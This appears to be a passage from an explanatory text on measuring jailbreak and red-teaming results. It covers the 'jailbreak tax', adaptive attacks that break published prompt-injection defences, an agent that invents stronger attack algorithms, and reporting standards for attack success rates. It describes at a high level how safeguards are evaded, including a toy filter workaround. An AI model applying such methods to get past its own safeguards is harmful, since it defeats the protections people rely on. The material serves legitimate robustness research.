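Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks also make a model less capable. They gave a model with its safety training removed jailbroken versions of requests, and gave GPT-4o jailbroken versions of ordinary exam questions. Neither model had any reason to refuse, so worse answers had to come from the jailbreak. The jailbreaks best at overcoming refusals tended to lower the quality of the answers most.

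### The jailbreak tax

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this loss more precisely by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse mathematics or biology questions, then jailbroke them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to involve things like weapons, so that the model's safety training made it refuse. As a control, they reworded the same problems to involve unicorns.

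If $B$ is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse and $J$ is the accuracy of the answers that the jailbreak obtains, the jailbreak tax is

$$\frac{B-J}{B}.$$

Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. PAIR reduced its accuracy by as much as 91%, which would leave about 8%. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, reduced accuracy only slightly. On Claude, PAIR and TAP got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. A jailbreak's success rate did not clearly indicate how much it reduced accuracy.

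Some of the accuracy lost under PAIR may come from the attacker model, which rewrites the request. If it drops a number from a mathematics problem, the problem no longer has the same answer. Nikolić and colleagues tried to prevent this with a variant that told the attacker model to change only the text around the question. The loss would still matter in a real attack, because the person running it gets a poor answer whichever model is at fault.

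The jailbreak tax, the performance a model loses when jailbroken, seems to be shrinking. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reported average losses of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning. Nikolić and colleagues had found that more capable models did not have smaller losses among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. The choice of jailbreaks may explain the difference, since 19 of the 28 in the newer study used ciphers, which weaker models often failed to decode. Losses in that study also averaged 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least.

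None of the 28 jailbreaks needed an attacker model to write it, so the study doesn't show how much PAIR would degrade a frontier model's answers. The study also reports the best result from ten ways of asking each question, on the grounds that a real attacker would look for the best one. Even so, a developer would be unwise to count on jailbroken answers being bad.

### Stored attacks and attackers that adapt

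A static test replays a fixed collection of attacks against a defence. In an adaptive test, the attacker can study the defence and change its approach. Suppose a model must not say "purple", and its developer adds a filter that blocks every message mentioning a colour. If the stored attacks all ask about colours, the static test will measure a success rate of 0%. An attacker who experiments with the filter for a few minutes will instead ask for the name of the medal given to wounded American soldiers, which is the Purple Heart.

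In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. For each defence, they chose the method that seemed most promising: gradient-based optimisation, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model revised the best prompts, or human attackers. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

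Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, help a model keep track of its user's request when it reads untrusted text. Stored prompt injections succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with stored injections to 96% with the search. Against a defence called MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time without details of how the defence worked, and 95% with them.

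These rates show that an attacker can break the defences, but not how much effort that takes, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computation. They also warn against comparing the rates across defences, because the tests differed. On one subset of the tests, people succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The human figure pools the results of more than 500 competition participants, so it doesn't mean that one skilled person would beat the search.

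A model should at least have a low attack success rate on stored attacks. A low rate against a strong adaptive attacker is better evidence of robustness, although it shows only that this attacker failed.

An attack algorithm can become outdated. In *Claudini* (2026), a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 received 33 existing algorithms of the same general type as GCG, and a program that scored new ones under a fixed limit on computation. It then wrote, tested and revised its own algorithms without human help. The target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe for other systems. On 40 requests that the agent had not used in development, the best existing algorithm succeeded 47.5% of the time, while the best new algorithms from two separate runs succeeded 75% and 80% of the time.

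The 80% is probably a little high, because the researchers picked the best of about 100 algorithms by its score on those same 40 requests. A second experiment is more convincing because the agent developed its algorithms on three unrelated models, where the task was to make them output random tokens. The best algorithm then succeeded on all 50 prompt-injection tests against the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, compared with 82% for the best existing algorithm after automatic tuning.

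Most of the agent's progress came from combining and tuning known techniques, and it did much worse without the library of earlier algorithms. A defence that withstands the published attacks may therefore still fail against a new combination of them, which an agent can now find. *Claudini* proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum standard for testing a defence. The search requires the model's weights, which the developer always has.

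### What the red teamers were told to look for

Red-teaming instructions also influence the success rate, which is easy to overlook because papers often leave them out. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods and found that their instructions differed in 13 ways, including length, how precisely they named a risk, and whether they defined harm. The researchers then took five real sets of instructions for human testers and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. They had a language model follow each of the 45 versions and kept the attack method and the judge the same.

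| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Short, medium, long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| With examples, without | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm, without | 15.1%, 18.7% |
| Risk named broadly, more narrowly, very specifically | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |

The results for examples and definitions are the least certain. Those features varied only between the five original texts, so any other difference between the texts could explain the results. The researchers got similar results with a frontier model as the attacker and as the target, but they used the same five texts, so the problem remains.

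The estimated effect of the risk itself is more reliable, because the researchers assigned it. Changing the kind of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model (1.31). A factor of 1.24 would raise a success rate of 17% to about 20%. That difference is modest, but large enough to reverse a close comparison between two models whose testers had different instructions. If nobody told the testers to look for a certain kind of harm, its absence from their report is very weak evidence that the model won't produce it.

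### What a report needs to state

Both Chouldechova and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues recommend details that researchers should publish with a success rate. Together with the instructions and the type of test, these are:

- what counts as a success, including any score threshold, and whether the rate is a share of answers or of requests;
- how many attempts each request allowed, how many ran in parallel, and when the search stopped;
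- the exact version of the target, with its temperature, system prompt and filters;
- the attacker model, its instructions, and whether it could see the target's weights, probabilities or only its replies;
- the judge, its error rates for each target and attack, and whether it also guided the search;
- the requests and how the researchers chose them;
- the success rate of the unmodified requests with the same number of attempts;
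- whether the attacker could adapt to the defence, and how much computation it used;
- how much the result changed when the researchers repeated the whole experiment.

An experiment on the purple target could be reported only as a "72% attack success rate," or with a fuller summary such as this invented one: "Qwen3-8B, with black-box access and the instructions in the appendix, sent 25 separate prompts for each of 50 questions at temperature 0.8. A text search found the word in at least one answer to 36 of the questions. In two repeat runs, the count was 33 and 37. When we asked each original question 25 times without the attack, the word appeared for 4 questions."
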